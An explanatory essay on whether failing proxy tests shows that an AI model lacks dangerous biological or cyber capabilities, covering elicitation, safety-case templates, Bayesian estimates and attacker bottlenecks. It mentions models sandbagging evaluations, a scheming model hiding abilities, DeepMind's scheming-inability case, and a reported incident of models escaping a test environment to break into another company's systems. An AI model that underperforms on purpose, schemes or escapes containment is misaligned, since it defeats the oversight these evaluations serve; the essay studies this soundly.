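# When failing a proxy test shows that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

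## What a proxy test is and why failing one is read as safety

A proxy task is a safe, testable task that stands in for a harmful one. AI developers and outside evaluators, such as government institutes, use proxy tasks to find out whether a model could help someone cause mass harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. When a model fails the tasks, the developer often concludes that it could not do the harmful task either. A pass usually leads to a weaker conclusion, that there is cause for concern and somebody should run a harder test.

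People who infer that a model is safe because it failed a proxy test are making an inability argument. They claim that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Whether a failed test supports that claim depends on what the test was a proxy for, which model was tested, and how hard the testers tried to get a good result from it.

### Why evaluators use substitutes

Researchers cannot find out whether a model would help someone build a weapon by asking volunteers to build one with it. The test would be dangerous, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that it might violate national security law, the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Publishing the results could also spread harmful information. Governments classify much of the relevant data, particularly on what states do with AI. Researchers therefore use similar but harmless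 procedures instead, such as synthesising a pharmaceutical or culturing low-risk bacteria.

Performance on a proxy does not always predict performance in the real setting, especially when a person and a model work together, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes measuring how similar tasks are to one another and trusting a proxy only once it has predicted results on similar safe tasks. It suggests, as an example, that the proxy should account for more than a quarter of the variation in those results. That is a low bar for a safety claim, and nobody can check whether the proxy also predicts performance on the weapon task itself.

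### Threat models, thresholds and uplift

A threat model is an account of who might cause which harm, by which steps, and with what help from an AI model. A proxy test stands in for the situation that a threat model describes. Twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and their most common threat models were biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The attacker matters as much as the harm, because a model that is no help to a state laboratory might greatly help a biology graduate working alone, and the two would call for different tests. Evaluators therefore look for the limiting skill, the one whose absence most hinders a given attacker.

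A developer uses its threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it has said stronger safeguards are needed. In the 2025 policies that METR compared, Anthropic set one threshold at the point where a model could "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and deploy weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI set a similar one at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help compared with the tools available in 2021. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, lists other kinds of threshold that developers could set, such as a probability or severity of harm, or the amount of computing power used in training.

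Evaluators rule out a capability when they conclude from test results that the model is below the threshold, and rule it in when they conclude that the model has reached it. They can't score "significantly help" directly, so they have to turn it into tasks with right and wrong answers, and those tasks can leave out much of what the phrase means.

Both companies' wordings concern uplift: how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. The comparison is there because textbooks and search engines already help. An uplift trial compares people who have the model with people who do not, and Vaccaro and colleagues express the result as a ratio,

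$$U = \frac{\text{performance of person with model}}{\text{performance of person alone}}$$

so that 1 means no help and 5 means a fivefold improvement. If the person alone scores zero, the ratio has no finite value. They read that case as a warning that the model has made someone capable of a thing they could not do at all before.

Many cheaper tests examine the model by itself, without human participants. Developers train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, and in these tests a refusal can be scored the same way as ignorance. An attacker who gets around the refusals can still use the model's ability. Evaluators who want to measure ability therefore use a helpful-only model, a version without the training that makes it refuse. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than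 100 contributors, lists this among the ways to reduce how much tests underestimate the worst case. An inability argument comes close to requiring a helpful-only model, because the argument is about what the model could do without its safeguards.

### The usual workflow

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, reduce current practice to four steps:

1. List the routes by which the model could cause harm.
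2. Design proxy tasks that estimate its ability to help along those routes.
3. Try to get the model to do the tasks.
4. If it can, act: for example, hold back the release, or stop training until someone has resolved the risk.

Most of the work is in step 3, elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. Evaluators may rewrite the instructions, train the model further on similar problems, or add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model plan, use tools, keep notes and retry. They also decide on its affordances, meaning the tools, access, time, money and help available to the model or its user. Under-elicitation occurs when the model performs worse in testing than it could.

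Step 4 covers only the case where the model does well on the proxies. In practice, developers assume that if evaluators cannot make the model do well on them, it probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. Barnett and Thiergart observe that this assumption usually stays implicit, and they want regulators to make developers write it down and defend it premise by premise. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) shows how developers might write it down for cyberattacks, with proxy tasks derived from models of the risk and each sub-claim tied to a test result.

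### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Suppose the owner of a yard wants to know whether a two-metre fence will keep out a particular athlete, so he asks her to jump over a bar. She clears 1.80 metres, which gives him a lower bound on her ability. She can jump at least that high, and no later failure can change that. Then she knocks the bar off at 1.90. He learns much less from this, because she may have been wearing heavy boots, had only one attempt, or failed on purpose so that he would keep trusting the fence.

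To justify leaving the fence as it is, he needs an upper bound on the height she can clear. The fallen bar alone does not establish one. He would also have to argue that she had proper shoes, a run-up, several attempts and a reason to try, and that she will not come back with a ladder.

An AI model's test score can understate its ability. The model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, but a score can be far too low even without sandbagging. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a class of software flaws. With a new scaffold, Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% when it had several attempts. The original 5% was correct as a lower bound on the model's ability but worthless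 as an upper bound.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations which only observe behaviour cannot establish an upper bound on what a model can do. The *Singapore Consensus* comes close to the same conclusion. It says that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible, and that current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour".

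This would defeat every inability argument if it applied to every case, but Barnett and Thiergart make an exception in principle for misuse by people. The risk from misuse depends on how much an attacker could get out of the model, which may be much less than everything the model could do. If evaluators are better than the attacker at drawing out the model's abilities, and have things the attacker lacks (such as a helpful-only version or the means to train the model further), their failure is real evidence that the attacker would fail too. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a well-resourced state. They also thought it extremely likely that the evaluations of 2024 missed important routes or failed to draw out models' full abilities. Evaluators lose most of their advantage once the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, are public or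 stolen.

So evaluators may be able to set a useful upper bound on the model's capability, but only relative to a stated attacker. That bound depends at least as much on the evaluators' effort as on the score.

### Righetti's ladder

In *Dangerous capability tests should be harder*, an August 2024 post on the blog *Planned Obsolescence*, Luca Righetti described how the one-sided reading had worked until then. He asked readers to imagine the head of an AI company who runs harder and harder tests to find out whether the latest model could teach a layperson to make a biological weapon.

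Knowledge questions are the lowest level of proxy test. Models of the time already scored among the top 1% of entrants to the Biology Olympiad. The UK AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute) had tried questions that a web search would not answer, and models did about as well as doctoral students who had an hour for each question and could look things up. Passing settled very little, because laboratory work takes more than recall. A written procedure seldom works the first time, and somebody has to adapt it to the room and the equipment.

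The next test is troubleshooting. Experts give the model a laboratory procedure, describe what went wrong, and see whether it finds the fault. FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation that builds AI for science, had run such a test, and models scored well below doctoral researchers. This result reassures the imagined executive, who releases the model. But Righetti added in a footnote that the human participants had been allowed tools and the models had not. That difference may explain some of the gap.

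He ranked higher a test in which novices work in a real laboratory, some with a model and some with only the internet. Even a clear success in such a test would leave room for doubt, because the exercise might involve a virus far easier to make than a dangerous one, or a better laboratory than a terrorist would have. An attacker would also still have to obtain materials and plan an attack.

Righetti noted the "weird one-directionality" of proxy tests: a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Each pass therefore led to a harder test. He worried that models would pass every existing test before decision-makers agreed that passing any of them justified burdensome measures, so he proposed a far more demanding trial to settle the question.

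The ladder no longer describes what models can do. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI's o3 model had outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. In an uplift trial, models without the relevant safeguards had also given substantial help on proxy tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier trials, most of them small, had found little or no effect. The report still called for larger studies. Several leading developers no longer claim to rule out the capability.

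The reasoning has lasted better than the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a very similar ladder as industry practice. A developer may first compare a new model with an older one it already considers safe. If the new model does not score clearly lower, evaluators can test for "bottleneck" skills, which experts believe stand between an attacker and severe harm. If no bottleneck remains, they can have novices simulate a core sequence of steps in the attack, with and without the model. A weak enough result at any stage can end the inquiry with a finding of low risk. A strong result leads to safeguards or a more demanding stage, and the final simulation can also help quantify the risk. For models well behind the leaders, the first comparison is usually enough.

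### Why the reading appeals

Evaluators read failure on a proxy test as safety in large part because doing so saves time. They can run an automated set of questions fairly quickly, while an uplift trial can take months to plan, run and analyse, and developers keep releasing new models in the meantime. If a model fails the quick test, evaluators can skip the trial. They can also avoid experiments closer to the real danger. If a model cannot help a beginner grow harmless bacteria, there seems little reason to test it on something more dangerous.

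There is a better reason to read failure as safety if the proxy is easier than the harm, meaning that anyone able to do the harmful thing could also do the proxy. In that case, a model that fails the proxy cannot do the harmful thing, and the test's only mistakes are false alarms, in which harmless models pass and get safeguards they did not need. Developers can also add a safety margin by setting the test to raise an alarm below the dangerous level of capability, so that a model that improves between tests does not reach that level undetected. Most people would accept some unnecessary safeguards to avoid missing a model that could cause catastrophic harm.

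Failing a proxy test suggests safety only if the proxy is easier than the dangerous task, and a proxy can look easier without being so. FutureHouse's test used harmless biology, but it may have been harder for a model without tools than it would be for an attacker's model with them. Developers also have more reason to question a pass than a fail, because acting on a pass can mean delaying a product or restricting who may use it, whereas a fail lets the release go ahead.

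Five things can break the inference from failure to safety:

- The proxy may test a skill that the attacker already has or can do without, because another route to the harm goes round it.
- In some respect the proxy may be harder than the harmful step, so that a model fails the one and could still help with the other.
- Evaluators may under-elicit, through weak instructions and scaffolds or because the model sandbags.
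- The attacker may have affordances that the test withheld, such as software tools, specialist equipment or an experienced friend.
- A short test with few attempts may miss what a person could achieve by working with the model for weeks and starting again after each failure.

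## Writing out the argument from failure to inability

An evaluator who concludes that a model is safe because it failed a test relies on five claims that the test does not check. Each concerns one threat model at a time, such as an unskilled person who wants to attack a power company's computers.

1. The evaluators have found every route by which this attacker could cause the harm with the model's help.
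2. On each route, a model able to give the necessary help would also be able to pass the proxy task.
3. The evaluators got the best performance out of the model that it could give under the conditions of the test.
4. Those conditions included everything the attacker would have: tools, access, time, money and help from other people.
5. None of this will change for as long as anyone relies on the conclusion.

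If all five are true and the model failed every proxy task, it cannot help this attacker cause this harm. If one is false, a narrower conclusion may still hold.

| False premise | Evaluators can't conclude that the model | They may still conclude that the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Routes covered | is no help to the attacker | is no help on the routes they listed |
| 2. Proxy necessary for the harm | is no help on that route | cannot do the proxy task |
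| 3. Best performance | is unable to do the proxy tasks | did not do them in this test |
| 4. Attacker's means | could not do them for an attacker | cannot do them with what the test provided |
| 5. No change | will still be unable next year | was unable on the day of the test |

Poor elicitation weakens the argument most, because every other step starts from the claim that the model is unable to do the proxy tasks. If the model was able to do them but didn't, even a complete list of routes and a perfect set of tasks are of little use.

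### Three published versions

The three best-developed versions of this argument date from 2024, when AI developers relied mainly on inability arguments, according to *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024). In *Safety Cases* (2024), Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed that developers make a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in the setting where people will use it. They compared the possible arguments to reasons why a robber won't steal a diamond. An inability argument is like saying that the robber is an infant. Other arguments are like saying that he is in jail, that he is honest, or that a trusted security firm vouches that the diamond is secure.

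*Declare and Justify*, by Barnett and Thiergart, lists the assumptions they want regulators to make developers defend. *Safety case template for frontier AI*, by Arthur Goemans and colleagues, gives a full argument about one kind of harm, cyberattacks. The three versions contain much the same material but divide it differently.

| Premise | Clymer and colleagues | Barnett and Thiergart | Goemans and colleagues |
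|---|---|---|---|
| Routes covered | Testers are "sufficiently competitive" with attackers, and with the AI, at finding routes | Threat modelling is comprehensive | Testers have picked the right risk models; monitoring catches new kinds of attack |
| Proxy necessary | A model that cannot do the proxy cannot carry out the strategy | Same | Tasks and pass marks are adequate |
| Best performance | Model fails even after further training, and such training reliably brings out ability | Elicitation is adequate | Neither weak effort nor sandbagging lowered the score |
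| Attacker's means | No separate premise; the model is assumed to be unrestricted | Treated as part of elicitation | Treated as part of the test set-up and elicitation |
| No change | Model stays incapable throughout the period of use | Seven further assumptions, all about future models | Developer monitors, revises the case and can withdraw the model |

Clymer and colleagues make the strongest claim, which is that the model would be harmless in any realistic setting, even if the developer published it with every restriction removed. The attacker's identity still matters when they discuss scaffolds. Testers are unlikely to find the best scaffold for every task, so Clymer and colleagues ask only that testers do as well as the attackers they are worried about. To show that, a developer has to work out who those attackers are, what resources they have and how motivated they would be.

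Barnett and Thiergart are the plainest about necessity. Success at the proxy must be a requirement for success at the dangerous task, and one unanticipated way round the proxy ruins the safety argument. Some of the illustrative proxies in *Safety Cases* do badly by this standard. One threat is an AI system that supports itself on the internet and accumulates money, and the sample proxy is whether it can open an account on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. A system could fail at that and earn money some other way. (The table of examples was only meant to show the workflow.)

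Barnett and Thiergart's seven additional assumptions are for developers who use today's tests to predict what the next model can do. They include that warning signs appear early enough before the dangerous ability to leave time to act, and that evaluators are tracking everything that makes models more capable. None covers an already released model that becomes more useful because somebody has written a better scaffold for it. Clymer and colleagues do cover that case, and would have the developer either watch for such advances or show that the model is far from dangerous.

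The two papers also differ on what should happen when a premise lacks support. Clymer and colleagues would have evaluators judge the case as a whole, alongside a "risk case" that outside experts have written against it. Barnett and Thiergart would allow no inference beyond the specific tests, and for high-risk systems they would have regulators halt development.

### How the cyber template works

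Goemans and colleagues build their template from claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. They write down any assumption an argument depends on as a side-claim. They also record defeaters, which are reasons a claim might not hold.

The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues split this claim into one about conventional attacks and one about novel attacks. For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each combining a type of attacker, a method and a target, and tests at least the easiest. In their example, a "technical non-expert" looks for flaws in critical national infrastructure and exploits them. The developer has to show that the model would not raise this person to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".

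No one can test that directly, so the template substitutes two sets of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. One set tests discovering flaws and the other tests exploiting them. The claim at the bottom of the argument, that the model did not score higher than the apprentice baseline, is narrow enough to check. Evidence for it includes the score, a second review of the result and a record of how the evaluators tried to improve the model's performance.

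"Failed" therefore means that the model scored below a threshold somebody chose. Goemans and colleagues would ideally set the threshold by having people do the tasks, though study volunteers may not try as hard as criminals. In *Connecting Capability Evals to Danger Thresholds*, a talk about work at Anthropic, Duvenaud (2024) said his team tried to define danger as a combination of certain levels of hacking, planning and social engineering. After months of work, they felt they couldn't defend the combinations.

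The decision to test the easiest risk models rests on a second necessity premise that is easy to overlook. Goemans and colleagues reason that a model that can't enable basic attacks is unlikely to be a serious concern elsewhere. That is probably right if the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for models. It would be wrong for a model that does poorly on a beginner's exercise but can help an expert by reading through millions of lines of code.

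Novel attacks have no proxy tasks, because nobody knows what to test. The developer instead promises to monitor how people use the model, to revise the safety case when something new appears, and to take the model offline in an emergency. This half of the template isn't really an inability argument, and it would do little for a model whose weights are public, since the developer cannot withdraw copies.

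The template lists eight defeaters:

- Harm from a novel attack may happen faster than the developer can notice and respond.
- Developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product.
- Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the list of risk models may be incomplete.
- Evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks that the model does badly.
- Combined scores may miss the way skills interact.
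- Attackers may not disclose the improvements they have made to a model.
- A state may have better training data than the evaluators, such as a private collection of software flaws.
- A model that schemes might get past attempts to train the ability out into the open.

Goemans and colleagues suggest remedies for some of these and leave the rest to whoever writes a real case. They also claim, without giving evidence, that tasks and pass marks are the only things about a proxy that need checking, and that weak effort and sandbagging are the only important causes of under-elicitation.

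### How sure each premise has to be

The template treats each claim as either established or not, which Goemans and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to put probabilities on it. They expanded one small piece, the claim that a developer would detect a new kind of attack and have the model offline within seven days. It rests on seven components, all of which have to hold. If they are independent and equally likely, 95% confidence in the whole requires

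$$p^7 = 0.95, \qquad p \approx 0.993$$

or about 99.3% confidence in each. Barrett and colleagues doubted that anybody could be that sure of, say, whether executives would really switch off a profitable model within a day.

The same arithmetic applies to the five premises. If the premises are independent, evaluators who are 90% sure of each one should be only 59% sure that all five hold. To be 95% sure of all five, they need to be about 99% sure of each.

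These figures are rough. Several of the components may depend on the same staff and budget, so they are unlikely to be independent. The method also gives a developer who spells out twenty assumptions a lower number than one who mentions five, even if the longer argument is better. Barrett and colleagues point out both problems and treat the results as more useful for comparing arguments than as absolute probabilities.

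They also asked a panel of 50 simulated experts, all copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, how likely each of the eight defeaters was to hold. The panel put seven of them between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, a scheming model, at 19%. This is weak evidence, because the seven defeaters are very different but got nearly the same estimates, which may reflect how one small model answers questions more than cyber risk.

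Novel attacks are a harder problem. Before accepting a remaining doubt, a developer is supposed to estimate how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Barrett and colleagues note that this may not be possible for attacks nobody has thought of. They also note that monitoring does not solve this, because the doubt is about whether monitoring would catch those attacks.

### What a failure is worth

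Multiplying the premises together gives the probability that the whole argument holds. The probability that the model is harmless is a different number and usually a higher one, because a harmless model is still harmless if somebody makes a bad argument for it. To work it out, evaluators need to estimate how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test ($D$ for dangerous, $H$ for harmless), and how often each kind of model would fail ($F$). Bayes' rule then gives

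$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid H)\,P(H)}$$

In this invented example, a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and a harmless model fails the test 95% of the time. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 are dangerous and 900 are harmless, and 855 of the harmless ones fail. If a dangerous model fails only 5% of the time, 5 dangerous models also fail, so 5 of the 860 failing models, or 0.6%, are dangerous. If a dangerous model fails half the time, 50 of the 905 failing models, or 5.5%, are dangerous.

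| How often a dangerous model would fail | Chance that a failing model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 5.5% |
| 95% | 10% |

The test result is the same in every row. In the last row, the evaluators learn nothing from the failure, because dangerous and harmless models fail equally often. Duvenaud gives an example of such a test. A model that guessed his password just from looking at him would be frightening, but a model that can't may still be dangerous.

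A dangerous model can fail the test only if at least one of the first four premises is false. Evaluators can therefore use the 5% figure if they are 95% sure that all four premises would hold if the model were dangerous. They use the work on routes, proxies, elicitation and affordances to judge how sure they can be.

It is also easy to give the test credit for what the evaluators already believed. Barrett and colleagues recommend looking at how much the test changes the probability that the model is harmless. In the example, the worse test raises it from 90% to 94.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, while the better test raises it by 9.4 points.

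The starting probability deserves as much justification as the test. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites 2025 warnings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI that they could not rule out harmful biological, chemical or cyber capabilities in some of their models. For models like those, 10% may be too low. If the evaluators start at 50%, the chance that a model has the dangerous capability after failing is 5% with the better test and about 34% with the worse one.

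A second failed test may add a lot of evidence or none. If a model fails the test that dangerous models fail half the time, and then fails a second test of the same quality for unrelated reasons, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 5.5% to about 3%. If it failed both because the evaluators withheld the same tool, the chance stays at 5.5%. Five failed benchmarks that share a weak scaffold may provide little more evidence than one.

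### Whether a test can show that an ability is absent

Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on a model's capabilities, because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out all of them. A model that lacks one part of a skill might even learn it from material in its instructions.

For these reasons, failing a test can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a developer doesn't need proof to decide whether to release it. In the example, failing the better test cuts the odds of danger by a factor of 19, from 1 in 9 to 1 in 171, and most people would call that strong evidence. Some cases are also easy, such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which Clymer and colleagues consider unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Evidence of inability can also come from how a model was built. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases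 for AI scheming* points out that GPT-2's architecture and training data are enough to show that it cannot process audio.

Barnett and Thiergart are right when they put the point more narrowly and say that failure to elicit a capability "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that the capability is missing. Evaluators cannot tell from a score which row of the table they are in. They have to find that out separately, for instance by running the same tasks with the same methods on a model they already know has the skill.

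Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse by people extends beyond elicitation to the premises about routes and proxies. They think developers might be able to justify these premises too, if evaluators can find every route that attackers would find and understand those routes as well as the attackers do. This is hardest to show when the attacker is a state, because states keep their abilities secret and evaluators don't know how good they have to be.

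Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify the premises for an AI system that acts on its own against its developer's wishes. The system might notice routes that no person would think of, or take a route in an inhuman way that doesn't require the skill in the proxy task. Evaluators would have to elicit its full abilities, not just what a human attacker could elicit, and the system might be better at using those abilities than they are at eliciting them. Training on worked examples can expose a skill that a model is hiding, but only where people can supply the examples. The premise about affordances is also weaker, because a sufficiently autonomous system could obtain tools that nobody meant to give it.

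Google DeepMind has attempted the argument for this harder case. It claimed that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that the model would need both stealth and an understanding of its own situation, and that it had done poorly on proxy tasks for them. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) asked whether those results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks them in real use.

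The reviewers also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, though nobody had hidden anything. The comparison is imperfect because the crash was an accident and DeepMind was writing about a system with aims of its own. But it shows that one bad change can get through ordinary checks and do enormous damage. A model that could make such a change might still fail every test of stealth.

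## Finding the skill that limits the attacker

A failed test is reassuring only if it covers a skill that the attacker lacks and would need to get from the model.

Take an invented attack with three steps. An attacker working without a model has a 0.9 chance of getting through the first step, 0.05 through the second and 0.9 through the third. If the steps are independent and the attacker has one try at each, the chance of completing the attack is

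$$0.9 \times 0.05 \times 0.9 = 0.0405$$

or about 4%. A model that raises the middle step to 0.5 makes success ten times as likely, at about 40%. A model that makes the attacker certain of the first step adds only a ninth, which takes the total to 4.5%.

If a model fails a test of the first step, evaluators can rule out that extra ninth. But the model may still help with the second step, and with perfect help on the second and third steps the attacker would succeed 90% of the time. If the model instead fails a sound test of the second step, the attacker has to complete that step unaided, so their chance of success stays at or below 5% however much the model helps with the other steps.

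More generally, if an attacker completes a step with probability $p$, perfect help on that step can multiply the chance of overall success by at most $1/p$. This maximum is 20 for the middle step and about 1.1 for each of the others. The limiting skill is the one with the largest maximum. A trained specialist might have a 0.9 chance at the middle step too. If so, evaluators can infer almost nothing about the danger from specialists when a model fails at that step.

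### How evaluators look for it

Nobody has a table of success rates for real attackers, so evaluators break an attack into steps, ask experts which steps are hardest, and study what stopped people who tried.

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares what an attacker already has (money, expertise, equipment, contacts) to a partly built ladder, to which a model may add rungs. CSIS wants evaluators to state what the attacker starts with, which bottleneck the model eases, and which physical constraints remain. One of its examples is a 2026 experiment in which researchers used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, 16 of which worked. The researchers were experts with specially trained models and a laboratory for screening the results, so the experiment shows that AI models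 can help people like them but is little evidence that the models would help a novice.

Past cases can suggest where an attacker would get stuck. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) discusses whether a chatbot could have supplied knowledge that Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried and failed to make biological weapons, lacked. It also discusses this for an al-Qaeda scientist trained in food microbiology. The paper acknowledges that Aum had other reasons for failing. Failed programmes tend to have lacked several things at once, and their histories don't show which of these, if supplied, would have been enough for them to succeed.

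According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), key evidence about malicious actors and their technical bottlenecks in biology is confidential, so readers often cannot check a developer's claim to have tested the limiting skill.

### The costly stages of a cyberattack

Cyberattacks leave better records. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, used those records to work out which stages cost attackers most. They work at Google DeepMind, and their framework has four parts:

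1. Choose a "basket" of typical attacks. They drew on more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and settled on seven types, including phishing and attacks on previously unknown flaws.
2. Divide each attack into stages and find the bottlenecks.
3. Build or choose tests for those bottlenecks.
4. Run the tests and estimate how far the model would lower the attacker's costs.

For the second part, Rodriguez and colleagues analysed records of past breaches and recruited ten of Google's offensive security experts. The experts estimated how many days of work and how much money it would take to repeat 13 damaging attacks from 2010 onwards, such as Stuxnet and WannaCry. They were asked to assume that a Google security expert of median skill would do the work without AI. The researchers converted the days into dollars and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total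 cost.

| Stage | Attacks (of 13) in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the malicious tools ("weaponization") | 9 | 36% |
| Gathering information on the target | 7 | 19% |
| Pursuing the goal once inside | 5 | 18% |
| Exploiting a flaw | 4 | 10% |
| Delivering the tools | 4 | 8% |
| Controlling them remotely | 3 | 6% |
| Installing them | 2 | 3% |

The third figure in the last column falls to 11% without one very expensive case, the SolarWinds intrusion of 2020.

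The gains look smaller here than in the three-step chain because the resources spent on each stage add up, whereas probabilities multiply. A model that did all the weaponization would save this attacker about 36% of the resources on average, and one that did all the installation would save 3%. The estimates are also for an attacker who could do every stage given enough time. An amateur might be unable to complete a stage that takes few resources, and the survey can't show which stage that would be, so an inability argument about amateurs needs a separate survey.

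Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and often overlook evasion, obfuscation and persistence, which means staying in a system after breaking in. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, 50 unpublished capture-the-flag exercises, and it solved 11. It succeeded on 40% of the work on operational security, such as avoiding detection, and 30% of the work on developing malicious software, but only about 6% of the work on exploiting flaws. Evaluators who tested only exploitation would have seen the model fail almost completely and missed what it did best.

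They did not think that gap made the model dangerous. They thought the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities, and avoiding detection matters mainly in the later stages, which the experts had rated as needing few resources. That judgement was about one early-2025 model, and it soon became outdated. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models had found an unknown flaw, given themselves greater privileges and moved from system to system, which are a good part of the steps in the attack chain.

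### Whether laboratory skill can be put into words

In biology, people disagree about which skill limits the attacker, and mostly about the role of tacit knowledge. This is know-how that is hard to put into words, such as a feel for when a cell culture is going wrong. If novices fail mainly because they lack it, a model that only produces text may not help them much, and a written test of the model measures the wrong skill.

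Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, holds a similar view. He points out in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that producing a virus "is not as simple as" putting genetic material into cells and hoping. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) argues more broadly that information alone cannot cause harm, because someone must still physically make, test and release something. Based on the evidence available at the time, it concluded that public language models did not meaningfully increase the risk beyond what the internet already allowed.

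The best-known reply is *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It makes a three-part argument that safety assessments create a false sense of security when they rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier.

The first is conceptual. Tacit knowledge stops being tacit once somebody puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey therefore divide the know-how a technical project needs into separate capabilities, and argue that a model can give verbal guidance on many of them.

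Their second piece of evidence is a past case, which *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) describes at length. The Norwegian terrorist Anders Breivik had no scientific training, yet he built a bomb in 2011 with information from the internet. Written instructions were not enough, so he had to choose between alternatives and repeatedly work out why something had failed, and he did both without a teacher. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in the laboratory.

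Third, they held long conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that each gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA.

The conversations show that the models could produce the words, but not that a novice could follow them. The Breivik case is stronger on that point because he did the work, but it concerns chemistry and is a single example, picked because it succeeded. Aum Shinrikyo is a single failure and could equally be used to argue the opposite. Breivik's success also weakens part of Brent and McKelvey's conclusion. He managed without an AI model, so if a determined person can acquire the know-how from the web, the barrier was already low and a model adds less to the danger than they suggest. A model might still save such a person months, or help somebody less persistent.

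Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, try to narrow the dispute by separating out "somatic" tacit knowledge, which people learn by working with their hands. They agree that developers' tests at the time failed to measure it. But written questions can test other kinds of tacit knowledge, and Ho and Berg observe that expert virologists do not seem to consider manual skill much more important than other obstacles, such as access to a well-equipped laboratory. Developers barely tested for that access either, though many people already have it.

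The limiting skill may also differ between attackers. In their June 2025 preprint, Brent and McKelvey criticized benchmarks for overlooking the help a model gives to people who are already skilled. An experienced virologist has the practical skill and perhaps the laboratory, but might lack a specialist's knowledge of one particular problem. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 withheld practical detail but discussed concepts freely. Its testers thought this would probably limit how much the model helped novices, while still helping experienced people with research direction.

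### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio also built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which both sides cite. It has 322 questions about practical virology, many with images. A typical question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and asks which of several factors matter. The writers aimed for questions that a web search would not answer and that tested tacit knowledge, as far as a written question can. They left out general molecular biology and anything overtly hazardous.

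Experts do badly on the test. SecureBio had about three dozen virologists answer questions in their own specialities with access to the internet, and they averaged 22.1%. The format probably accounts for some of the low scores, because an answer counts only if it includes every correct option and no wrong one.

| Who took the test | Score |
|---|---|
| Expert virologists, in their own specialities | 22.1% |
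| Novices using language models | 28% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | about 54% |

The score for novices comes from a study by the company Scale AI. Hindustan Times reported it alongside scores of 55% to 61% for the latest models working alone. Those scores are a little higher than SecureBio's, perhaps because the testers used different questions or settings. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken the test and refused none of the questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives the figure of about 54% for that model without Codex, OpenAI's software for running it as an agent. More recently, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) described mixed changes from earlier models and no distinct step change in biology.

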